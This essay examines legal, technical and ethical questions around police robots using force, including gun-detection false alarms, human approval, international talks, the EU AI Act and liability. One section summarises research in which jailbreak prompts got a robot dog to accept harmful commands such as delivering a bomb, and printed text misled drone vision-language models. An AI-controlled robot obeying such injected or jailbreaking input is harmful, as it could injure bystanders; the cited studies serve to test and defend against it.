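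In a related paper the same year, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?*, the philosopher Peter Asaro examined whether robots could meet the legal and moral requirements for police force. In other work, he accepted that engineers might teach a robot to recognize raised hands but thought subtler judgments would be much harder. For example, a man with a broken arm can raise only one hand, and a deaf man may keep walking because he hasn't heard the order to stop.

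Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) makes the fullest case against autonomous force. The group argues that software would have difficulty meeting the human rights standards of necessity, proportionality and last resort. It could miss clues in a person's voice or face, couldn't weigh one harm against another as people do, and couldn't talk a frightened man into surrendering. People may also behave differently in front of a machine. Someone who doesn't know what the robot is telling him to do may panic, and the software may mistake his fear for a threat.

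Human Rights Watch thinks it unlikely that software will ever interpret people as well as a person does. That is a risky prediction, because AI has improved very quickly and police officers often misread people too. The point about how suspects behave in front of a machine is stronger, because it depends on the suspect as well as the software. It also applies to remotely operated robots, although their operators can explain who they are and answer questions.

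The group's argument from dignity is that a machine can't understand the value of a life, and that software which selects people by their heat, weight or shape reduces them to data. This argument doesn't depend on accuracy, so someone who accepts it should oppose autonomous force even if it would kill fewer innocent people than officers do. Test results won't settle their disagreement with people who reject the argument and mainly want to know the error rate.

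One argument for autonomy is that software doesn't feel fear or anger or get tired. Its makers can program it to let a suspect destroy the robot rather than shoot back. Hamilton and Shackelford argue in *Robocops to the Rescue* (2025) that robots and other technology could reduce misconduct by making policing more objective and cutting the number of face-to-face encounters.

But a remotely operated robot also reduces face-to-face encounters and keeps the officer out of danger, so it is fairer to compare software with an operator behind an armored truck than with a terrified officer in a doorway. Software's remaining advantages over that operator are faster reactions, more consistent behavior, and the ability to keep working if someone jams the radio link. Quick reactions matter for a fast drone, but software can use them to steer around obstacles while a person decides whom, if anyone, to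 hit.

Software is not impartial just because it feels no anger. Isaacs and colleagues warn that a program trained on past enforcement records may learn where police chose to look for crime instead of where most of it happened. Similarly, a robot trained on records of police force could treat some people as more dangerous because officers had done so.

The best argument for software is that engineers can put the same program through thousands of staged encounters before it meets a real suspect, which no department could do with every officer. To be 95% confident that a robot attacks the wrong person in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, however, testers would need about 30,000 encounters without a mistake. Simulations could supply that many, but they might omit the conditions that cause mistakes in real encounters. A major software update would also require new tests, because an error in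 it could reach every robot of that model overnight, whereas an officer's bad habits affect mainly his own calls.

### One real alarm in a hundred

A very accurate detector can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one in 100,000 people who pass a camera is an armed attacker, and the software catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

If ten million people pass the camera, 100 of them are attackers, and the software catches 99. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 people, or about 10,000. Only 99 of about 10,100 alarms are real, which is roughly one in a hundred. In general, if *p* is the share of attackers, *s* the share of them that the software catches and *f* its false alarm rate, then:

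Share of alarms that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends mainly on the false alarm rate, and catching the last 1% of attackers would hardly change it. For half of the alarms to be real, that rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, and for 99% to be real, to about one in ten million. At a rate of 0.1% per student per day, a high school with 1,700 students would have almost two false alarms a day, or about 300 in a school year. A robot that used force on every alarm would be intolerable, even if it used only pepper gel.

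These figures are for routine scanning. If someone has just reported shots and the software is looking at 20 people in a hallway, one of whom is the attacker, *p* is 5% and about 98% of alarms will be real. The case for autonomous force is therefore strongest in an emergency that people have already confirmed.

Even then, a person with a gun isn't necessarily a threat. The hallway may contain an attacker, two police officers and an armed school employee. A perfect gun detector would flag all four, and a robot that attacked everyone it flagged would be wrong about three of them. The robot would need to work out who is shooting at whom, which is closer to the judgment that Heyns and Asaro had in mind.

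Checking twice helps less than it seems to, because an object that looks like a gun in one frame will probably look like a gun in the next. If the second check had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, about 91% of the alarms that passed both would be real, even in routine scanning.

### Baltimore County, October 2025

On the evening of October 20, 2025, a student named Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The school's gun-detection software, made by Omnilert, flagged an image of him as a possible gunman, apparently because of his crumpled Doritos bag. Police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him.

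The school district's security staff had already reviewed the alert and canceled it because they saw no weapon. The principal didn't know this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for more officers. Police handcuffed Allen even though staff had caught the software's mistake. Omnilert said the system had worked as intended because its purpose was to show people an image quickly.

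A false alarm would be more dangerous if alarms launched armed drones, as one sentence of the Boerne draft contract would require. A pilot could still look at the boy and see a snack bag. If software also decided whether to use force, canceling the alarm a minute later would be too late.

Other detectors have made different mistakes. In January 2025, Omnilert's software failed to detect the pistol a student used to kill a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, because of his position relative to the cameras. A figure such as 99% usually describes guns that the camera can see, not guns in bags or around corners. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which makes walk-through scanners, of exaggerating what its scanners could do. The agency said the scanners missed a knife later used to stab a student, while flagging laptops and water bottles.

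These cases show what kinds of errors occur but not how often. Outsiders can't calculate error rates without knowing how many people each system scanned, how many alarms it raised and how many weapons it missed. Vendors rarely publish all three figures for their installations.

### Robots that run on language models

Engineers increasingly use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to turn spoken instructions into a robot's movements. These models make a robot more flexible than a gun detector and might help it interpret speech, such as a man saying his arm is broken, but they also create new ways for it to fail.

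Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked several models to judge tasks for a robot. Every model approved at least one that could cause serious harm, such as taking away someone's mobility aid. Robey and colleagues showed in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) that carefully worded prompts could get a commercial robot dog to accept harmful commands, including one to deliver a bomb. Today's models are much more capable than those tested and may refuse more often. The results suggest that developers need to test for such failures, but they are weaker evidence of how often a new robot would fail.

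A suspect might also be able to manipulate what the robot sees. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano and colleagues placed printed text in view of robots that used models that interpret both images and language. In one test, lettering on an ordinary car led a drone's software to mistake the car for a police car. A robot that could use force on its own would have to resist such tricks, because a gunman could use them to protect himself or to direct the robot at somebody else.

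### When human approval is a real check

One compromise is for software to propose a target and an officer to approve it. North Dakota's law would probably allow this, since a person would still activate the weapon. The protection the officer's approval gives depends on what he can see, how long he has to decide and what happens if he says no.

The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers in Gaza sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person a program called Lavender marked as a target, mainly to check that he was male. The army disputed this and said analysts examined targets independently. If the report is right, the approval was close to a formality. Most civilian men would have passed the check, so it did little to catch the program's most likely mistake, which was marking a civilian man as a target.

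A police officer could easily end up in a similar position. Suppose he gets a still picture with a red box around a "gun" and a button labeled "approve." He is looking at the same image the software got wrong, and the box leads him to expect a gun. A live view from another camera or a call to a teacher in the room would give him independent evidence. Even then, people make mistakes. In December 2025, ZeroEyes software flagged a student at a Florida middle school who was holding a clarinet like a rifle, and the school went into lockdown even though the company has people review its alerts.

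Better software can make the human check worse. If 98 alarms in a hundred are real, the officer will get used to approving them, and the people in the other two cases depend on him to notice the mistake. An officer who sees 99 false alarms in a hundred will instead get used to dismissing them and may dismiss the real one. A department can measure how readily officers approve alarms by planting false ones among the real ones in training exercises. If officers approve most of the planted alarms, the department shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard.

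The officer's workload also matters. Isaacs and colleagues cite a prediction that one officer could eventually supervise dozens of patrol robots. An officer supervising 24 robots has an average of two and a half seconds per minute for each. By default, a robot should not use force unless the officer approves it. If a department let robots act unless the officer objected within a few seconds, a busy or distracted officer would authorize force by doing nothing.

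The officer also has to be free to refuse. If police officers expect trouble for rejecting a proposed use of force, as some of Campo's military drone crews apparently did, they will reject too few. Adding reviewers may not help. Isaacs and colleagues note that when several people watch the same video, each may feel less responsible, although a group may also be calmer. They think this needs more study. In the meantime, a department could name one officer who must approve the force and let anyone else watching stop it.

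Finally, refusing to authorize force has to stop the robot from using it. In Baltimore County, the reviewers judged the alarm correctly, but the people about to act on it didn't learn of their decision. Human Rights Watch adds that operators must understand how the system works and be able to intervene, and that there should be limits on where, for how long and against what kinds of targets it operates. An officer who approves force against "anyone in this building with a gun" for the next hour hasn't approved it against any particular person.

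### The Geneva talks

On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Later that month, Guariglia used the talks to argue that armed robots are a problem for American cities as well as for armies.

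He is right about the problem, but the talks may do little about the police. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which applies to armed conflicts and expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. Governments could give a new agreement under the convention a wider scope, but they have mostly discussed war. Such rules could matter in Haiti if the fighting there counts as an armed conflict, but they would not normally cover a standoff in Dallas or a protest in Delhi.

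The talks also concern "lethal" autonomous weapons. Privacy International (2026), a campaign group, notes objections that the word "lethal" limits scrutiny of these weapons. The objection matters especially for policing, because the first police robot to use force on its own will more likely carry pepper gel or a Taser than a gun.

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that applies to policing as well as war and bans autonomous weapons that target people. It counts at least 129 countries in favor of negotiating binding rules. It also wants the negotiations held in a forum that decides by vote, because members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons work by consensus and a single government can block an agreement.

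A weapons treaty could apply to the police but restrict them less than soldiers. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits tear gas as a method of warfare but allows it for domestic riot control. Governments that want autonomous crowd-control drones could ask for a similar exception in a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Human rights law already applies to police robots, whatever the outcome of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. In the general comment that also covers the planning of police operations, the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that states should not use autonomous weapons in war or peace unless their use conforms with the right to life. But the comment is guidance on interpreting a treaty, and each government is the first to judge whether its own weapons meet that condition.

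### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, unlike the Geneva talks, clearly covers police. It exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, but not ordinary law enforcement. The Act doesn't ban autonomous force, and its list of "high-risk" police uses includes lie detectors and programs that assess evidence or predict whether someone will commit a crime, but not weapons or the use of force.

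An armed robot could still come under the act if its software also recognizes faces. The act tightly restricts police use of live face recognition in public places. Even where police may use it, they can't make a decision that harms someone's legal position solely because the software produced a match. Using a robot that recognized a wanted man and shocked him without a human decision would almost certainly break that rule. Using a robot to attack anyone holding a gun might not break it, if the robot didn't identify the person.

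For high-risk systems, the act also requires that people be able to understand, override and stop the software, and that they know about the tendency to trust it too much. When software identifies people at a distance, two people must normally confirm a match, although the law can waive this for police. These are sensible rules for human approval, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

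North Dakota's condition that software must not be able to activate a weapon is more direct than anything in the AI Act. It binds only police in North Dakota, but another legislature could copy it without waiting for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and could also require the person who activates the weapon to be watching the target live.

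## Who answers when a police robot injures someone

A rule that an officer must activate the weapon ensures that at least one person chose to use force, but others may share responsibility. Suppose police are searching an apartment building for a gunman, and software on a ground robot flags a tenant on the stairs as armed because he is carrying a long umbrella. A lieutenant watching the video orders the operator to pin the tenant with the robot, which breaks his hip.

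The tenant could sue the operator, the lieutenant, the city, the robot's manufacturer and the company that supplied the software. If the city had hired a contractor to operate the robot, he could sue the contractor too.

| Defendant | Legal route | What the tenant must prove | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Civil rights suit; state claim for battery | He used unreasonable force | Qualified immunity |
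| Lieutenant | Civil rights suit | Her own order caused the unreasonable force | Qualified immunity; she relied on others' information |
| City | Civil rights suit | Its policy, custom or poor training caused the injury | Employing the officers isn't enough |
| Manufacturer | Product liability | A defect in the robot caused the injury | Police altered or misused the robot |
| Software supplier | Product liability or negligence | Faulty software caused the injury | Officers made the final decision |
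| Private contractor | State claim for negligence or battery; sometimes a civil rights suit | Its employee acted unreasonably | The Constitution may not apply to the company |

### Criminal charges

A lawsuit can win money for the tenant, but only prosecutors can seek a prison sentence. They could charge the operator or the lieutenant with assault under state law, or with manslaughter or murder if the tenant died. State law generally excuses an officer who reasonably believed the force was justified, and prosecutors usually have to disprove this defense beyond a reasonable doubt.

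A robot makes that harder because several people contributed to the belief. The operator can say that the software showed a gun and his lieutenant gave the order, while the lieutenant can say she expected him to speak up if he saw an umbrella. Obeying an order doesn't excuse an officer who knows the order is unlawful, but both of them may honestly have thought the tenant was the gunman.

Federal prosecutors would have to prove that an officer violated the tenant's constitutional rights "willfully." Since 1945, the Supreme Court has taken this to mean that the officer intended to violate a clearly defined right or recklessly disregarded it, so an honest mistake about an umbrella does not meet the standard.

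Charges are more realistic when someone has ignored a specific warning. In Bristol, commanders ordered a robot to drop a burning grenade after officers had warned them it could start a fire. A prosecutor could use such a warning to show recklessness, which doesn't require an intention to hurt anyone. The Dallas grand jury's decision not to indict offers little guidance because the jury gave no reasons.

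When a machine operates mostly on its own, the person supervising it may be the easiest to charge. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in 2023 and received three years' probation. An officer supervising autonomous robots could also be the one charged, even if his department had given him too many to watch.

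### Suing the officers

The tenant's main route to compensation would be Section 1983, a federal law from 1871 that lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting with state authority. He would have to prove that the force was unreasonable and that each officer he sued helped cause it. A supervisor isn't liable just because a subordinate broke the law, but this lieutenant could be liable for giving the order.

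The bigger obstacle is qualified immunity, a rule created by the Supreme Court that protects officials from paying damages unless they violated "clearly established" law. An officer can therefore use unconstitutional force without owing damages.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Zorn v. Linton* (2026) shows how closely an earlier case has to match. In 2015, a sergeant bent a protester's wrist behind her back to remove her from a sit-in at Vermont's capitol, and she alleged lasting injuries. An appeals court let her sue, relying on its own 2004 decision about officers who used the same hold on protesters. The Supreme Court reversed, with three justices dissenting. It reasoned that the 2004 decision had only sent the case to a jury without finding that anyone broke the law, and that nothing showed those protesters had received a warning like the sergeant's. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the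 majority was essentially demanding a factually identical case.

The tenant would probably struggle to win, because no court seems to have ruled on pinning someone with a robot, and even a case about wristlocks didn't settle the law on wristlocks. Isaacs and colleagues expect this problem to recur, since each new sensor or weapon gives police another way to argue that earlier cases don't apply. They cite a man who sued after police released a dog on him while he sat with his arms raised. He lost because the earlier ruling he relied on concerned a suspect who was lying down.

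The shortage of precedents can also perpetuate itself, because courts may grant immunity without deciding whether the force was lawful, which leaves the next victim without a precedent too. In *Fuhr v. City of Seattle* (2026), the Ninth Circuit upheld judgment for an officer who had shot a man fleeing with his baby daughter in his arms. According to Police1, the court based its decision on the lack of a similar case.

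The tenant's best reply would be that the robot is only a way to deliver force. His lawyer could look for cases in which officers crushed or pinned an unresisting person without a robot, and argue that any officer would understand those cases to cover robots too. The argument is easier with gas, because courts have already considered its effects on people in closed rooms.

In 2005, police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, used tear gas and stun grenades on Rudy Escobedo, an armed and suicidal man who had called 911 for help, and then shot him dead. A federal appeals court let his estate sue, noting that he had threatened nobody but himself, as Courthouse News reported. A lawyer for someone gassed by a robot would want to cite that ruling. After *Zorn*, though, police would answer that the ruling only let the case go to trial. The defendants eventually won, according to Justia's *Estate of Escobedo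 v. Martin* (2012).

Courts occasionally deny immunity even without a similar earlier case when the conduct was obviously unconstitutional. Driving a robot onto a man who had already surrendered and lain down might meet that standard, but mistaking an umbrella for a rifle probably wouldn't.

Even officers who lose a lawsuit rarely pay the damages themselves. In a 2014 study of police departments, the law professor Joanna Schwartz found that governments paid about 99.98% of the money that plaintiffs won in civil rights cases. This helps the tenant, because a city can afford to pay him, but it gives the officer at the controls less reason to fear a lawsuit.

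### The Dixmont lawsuit

Only one lawsuit over force by an American police robot seems to have received press coverage. Michael Grendell sued in federal court in September 2019 after the Maine State Police set off a robot's explosive charge and his house in Dixmont collapsed on him. The Bangor Daily News' *Police blew up his house and shot him* (2019) describes his complaint against 18 members of the state police and one member of the attorney general's office.

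Grendell claimed that the defendants had violated his constitutional rights, committed assault and battery, and discriminated against him because of his mental illness. He alleged that police had built a defective bomb with too much explosive and set it off when a New Hampshire tactical team with mental health training, whose help the state police had requested, was less than 15 minutes away. He sought damages and a court order barring the state police from bombing or shooting anyone again.

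The case settled in November 2020 for $400,000, according to the Bangor Daily News (2022). Grendell would have kept about $250,000 after legal costs, and his insurer refused to pay for the house. Neither article mentions a ruling on whether the bombing was lawful. The settlement set no precedent, so the next person to sue will face the same immunity defense.

His lawyers originally sought $120 million. The newspaper notes that Maine law caps damages against a government body or its employees at $400,000. But a state cap doesn't limit damages for a federal constitutional violation, so the cap probably isn't the whole explanation. Qualified immunity could have ended the federal claims, and a jury might have had little sympathy for a man who had shot at a neighbor and pleaded no contest to two felonies.

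The lawsuit also didn't stop the state police from using explosives. They set off the charge in Hiram in April 2020, seven months after Grendell sued and while his case was still open.

Audacy's *Texas man in a shootout with police apprehended* reports that the man whom Lubbock police gassed and drove over faced charges of aggravated assault against a public servant. It mentions no suit by him. People in his position often have to fight a criminal case before suing, and police use armed robots mostly on people whom jurors are unlikely to favor. The courts may not rule on force by robots until a robot injures someone like the tenant.

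### When the city is liable

A city can't claim qualified immunity, so it may be a better defendant than the officers when the technology is new. After the Philadelphia bombing, the city's leaders had immunity, but a jury found the city liable. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), however, a city isn't liable just because it employs an officer who broke the law. The tenant would have to show that the city's own policy or custom caused his injury, or that the decision came from an official with final authority to set policy.

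State law determines who the final policymaker for a city's police is. Federal courts have treated the Dallas city council, not the police chief, as the final policymaker for the Dallas police, so even Chief Brown's personal approval of the bomb might not have made the city liable.

A written policy could make the tenant's case much easier. If the council had approved a manual that let operators pin anyone the software flagged, he could blame his injury on the manual. If the city had no rule on robots, he would have to prove an unwritten custom or inadequate training. Perversely, a city might be safer in court with no rule than with a vague, permissive one, though it has little to fear from writing down a careful rule.

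To win a claim that the city failed to train its officers, the tenant would have to show that the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights. Courts usually look for a pattern of similar violations, which is hard to find when police have used a weapon only once. The Supreme Court has left open the possibility that a city could be liable without a pattern if the need for training is obvious, such as when it gives officers guns without teaching them when they may shoot. A city that let untrained officers use a robot to hurt people would be in much the same position.

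None of this helps against a state agency, because Section 1983 doesn't allow damages suits against states. That is presumably one reason Grendell sued 19 individuals.

### The manufacturer and the software supplier

Under product liability law, the tenant could argue that the robot had a dangerous design, that the factory built it badly, or that its manufacturer failed to warn police about a risk. If the brakes failed and the robot rolled onto him, he would have a good claim. If it did exactly what the operator told it to do, the manufacturer would reply that the police caused the injury.

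Manufacturers will often be able to argue that police altered the robot or used it for something it wasn't made to do. The robot in Dallas was made for bomb disposal, and police armed it with an explosive. Grendell's complaint alleged that the explosive device was defective, but blamed the police for assembling it.

A manufacturer can be liable even when the officers are not. In 2008, a federal jury in California cleared police officers over the death of Robert Heston, whom they had shocked repeatedly with Tasers. The jury found that the manufacturer had failed to warn police adequately about prolonged shocks, but assigned the company only 15% of the fault. A robot maker that knows its machine could crush someone's chest would be wise to warn police of that risk in the manual.

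Isaacs and colleagues would hold police liable for unlawfully harming someone with a robot that works as designed. If the robot malfunctions during a proper task, they would usually blame the vendor, unless police used it for something it wasn't built for or took it into a dangerously crowded place. They think police and vendor should perhaps both be liable when a robot completes its task in an unexpected and harmful way. A vendor could also be liable for failing to add a lock after a pattern of misuse had made further injuries foreseeable.

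The software supplier in the tenant's case would say that its program only raised an alert and that trained officers chose to act on it. It might add that software isn't a "product," a point on which American courts have disagreed. The tenant would answer that the company sold the program to police knowing they would act on its alerts. That argument is strong if the company advertised 99% accuracy, but weaker if it told police to check every image.

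A supplier might also try to blame the AI. Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has prohibited defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, indicates that the law's author was thinking mainly of chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves, but the wording is broad enough to cover police robots. The law should help plaintiffs who sue under California law, though it can't remove qualified immunity from a federal claim.

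### A private pilot at a school

If a pilot in Austin sprays the wrong student with pepper gel at a Florida high school, the student can sue the pilot's company for negligence or battery under state law. She can bring a civil rights suit only if the pilot counts as part of the state, because the Constitution generally doesn't restrict private companies.

Public funding alone doesn't make a private organization's actions those of the state. In 1982, the Supreme Court held that a private school hadn't acted as the state when it fired its teachers, although nearly all its funding was public. But in 1988 it held that a private doctor treating prisoners under a state contract did act for the state, because the state had a duty to provide that care and had delegated it to him. In 2005, a federal appeals court reached the same result for a casino guard in Detroit because Michigan law gave her the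 power to make arrests.

The student's case would fall between these. Her school district invited the company in, gave it access to the cameras and has a duty to keep students safe. But the draft contract from Boerne, Texas, leaves the company in sole control of its staff, and the pilots don't seem to have police powers. If a sheriff's deputy approved the spraying, a court would be much more likely to treat the pilot as acting for the state. Requiring a sworn officer's approval would therefore give students better legal protection and also provide a check on the pilot.

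The company might also be worse off than a police department if the Constitution did apply. In 1997, the Supreme Court refused qualified immunity to guards at a private prison, partly because market pressure already gave their employer reason to keep them from being too timid. A court could well apply the same reasoning to a drone company.

Section 1983 wouldn't help people injured by contractors working for a foreign government, such as Vectus Global in Haiti.

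### The responsibility gap

These legal routes mostly depend on finding someone at fault. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this may be impossible with machines that learn. We normally blame a machine's maker or operator because they could have predicted what it would do. If the machine changes its behavior as it learns, neither can predict it, so blaming them seems unfair. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

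In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. Suppose one commits a war crime. Neither its programmers nor the commander chose the target, and the programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could make mistakes. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

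The tenant's case has no such gap, because the lieutenant and the operator both decided to pin him. There would be one if the robot had picked him out and pinned him by itself.

Even then, the argument sets the standard of foresight too high. A police chief can know that a robot will sometimes hurt the wrong person without knowing who that will be. If she sends it into an occupied building anyway, she is responsible for taking that risk, much as a handler is responsible for releasing a dog into a dark house. Whatever one thinks of learning machines in general, police can easily do without robots that choose whom to hurt, since they do without them now.

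Some philosophers reply that a commander could close the responsibility gap by accepting responsibility in advance. Before each deployment, a police chief might sign an order stating where and for how long the robot may operate and how often it makes mistakes in tests, and agree to answer for whatever it does. One objection is that this makes her a scapegoat for something she can't control. That is a good reason not to convict her of a crime she didn't intend, but it hardly justifies letting her keep her job or excusing the city from paying compensation. A chief who is unwilling to risk answering for the robot shouldn't deploy it.

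Others think the problem is that too many people are responsible. The programmers, testers, buyers and commanders all contributed, and each can blame the others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate four problems that people tend to lump together: whether anyone deserves blame, whether those involved can explain what happened, whether officials answer to the public, and whether people take responsibility for preventing harm. The distinction is useful because the problems need different remedies. A city could compensate the tenant and publish a full explanation even if no one deserved to be punished.

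Isaacs and colleagues propose compensating victims without requiring them to prove fault in court first. They model this on the federal program for people injured by vaccines, which is funded by a tax on vaccines. Vendors and police departments would pay into a similar fund, with higher charges for more dangerous robots, and qualified immunity wouldn't apply. This would work well for the tenant. It would be harder to apply to a gunman whom police had injured lawfully, because few legislators would want to pay him, and the fund's administrators would then still have to decide whether the force was justified.

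### The records

Any of these claims depends on finding out what happened. The tenant would need the robot's video, a timed log of the operator's commands, the software's alert and version number, and the lieutenant's order with her name and the time. Without these records, he might not be able to tell whether the software made a mistake, the operator misread the picture or the radio link failed.

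No federal law seems to require police to keep all of this for ground robots. State rules cover parts of it:

- The annual reports under California's AB 481 are public, but they can be too vague to show what a robot did.
- Another California law generally requires police to release video within 45 days when their force kills or seriously injures someone, although they can delay it during an investigation. It should cover video from a robot's camera.
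- North Dakota's documentation rule for lethal weapons on robots doesn't extend to command logs.

The operator of a drone flown under the FAA's ordinary commercial rules must also report a serious injury to the agency within ten days. This is an aviation safety report, so the operator needn't explain who ordered the force or why.

Isaacs and colleagues would require operators to record whole deployments and police to delete the video after a set period unless it relates to an investigation. Police would have to release some videos, including those that show force, and outsiders would publicly review every use of force by robot. Perhaps their most practical idea is to lock the weapon until a supervisor approves the force and certifies that it follows the rules. If the robot logged that approval, people could later check who gave it. The public is still unsure who approved the charge in Hiram.

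Reporting rules also need someone to enforce them. San Francisco has some of the strictest reporting rules, but its police expanded their drone use beyond their written policy and evaded state and local oversight, according to *EFF to San Francisco Police* (Lipton and Hussain, 2026). Police can also withhold records from the public for years, as they did in Dallas.

A lawsuit can force police to hand over records only if the records still exist. Police have to preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect to be sued. In federal court, a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the police only if the police destroyed them deliberately. Automatically overwriting a robot's log every few days would probably not count as deliberate destruction, so before buying a robot, a city should settle how long its data will be kept.
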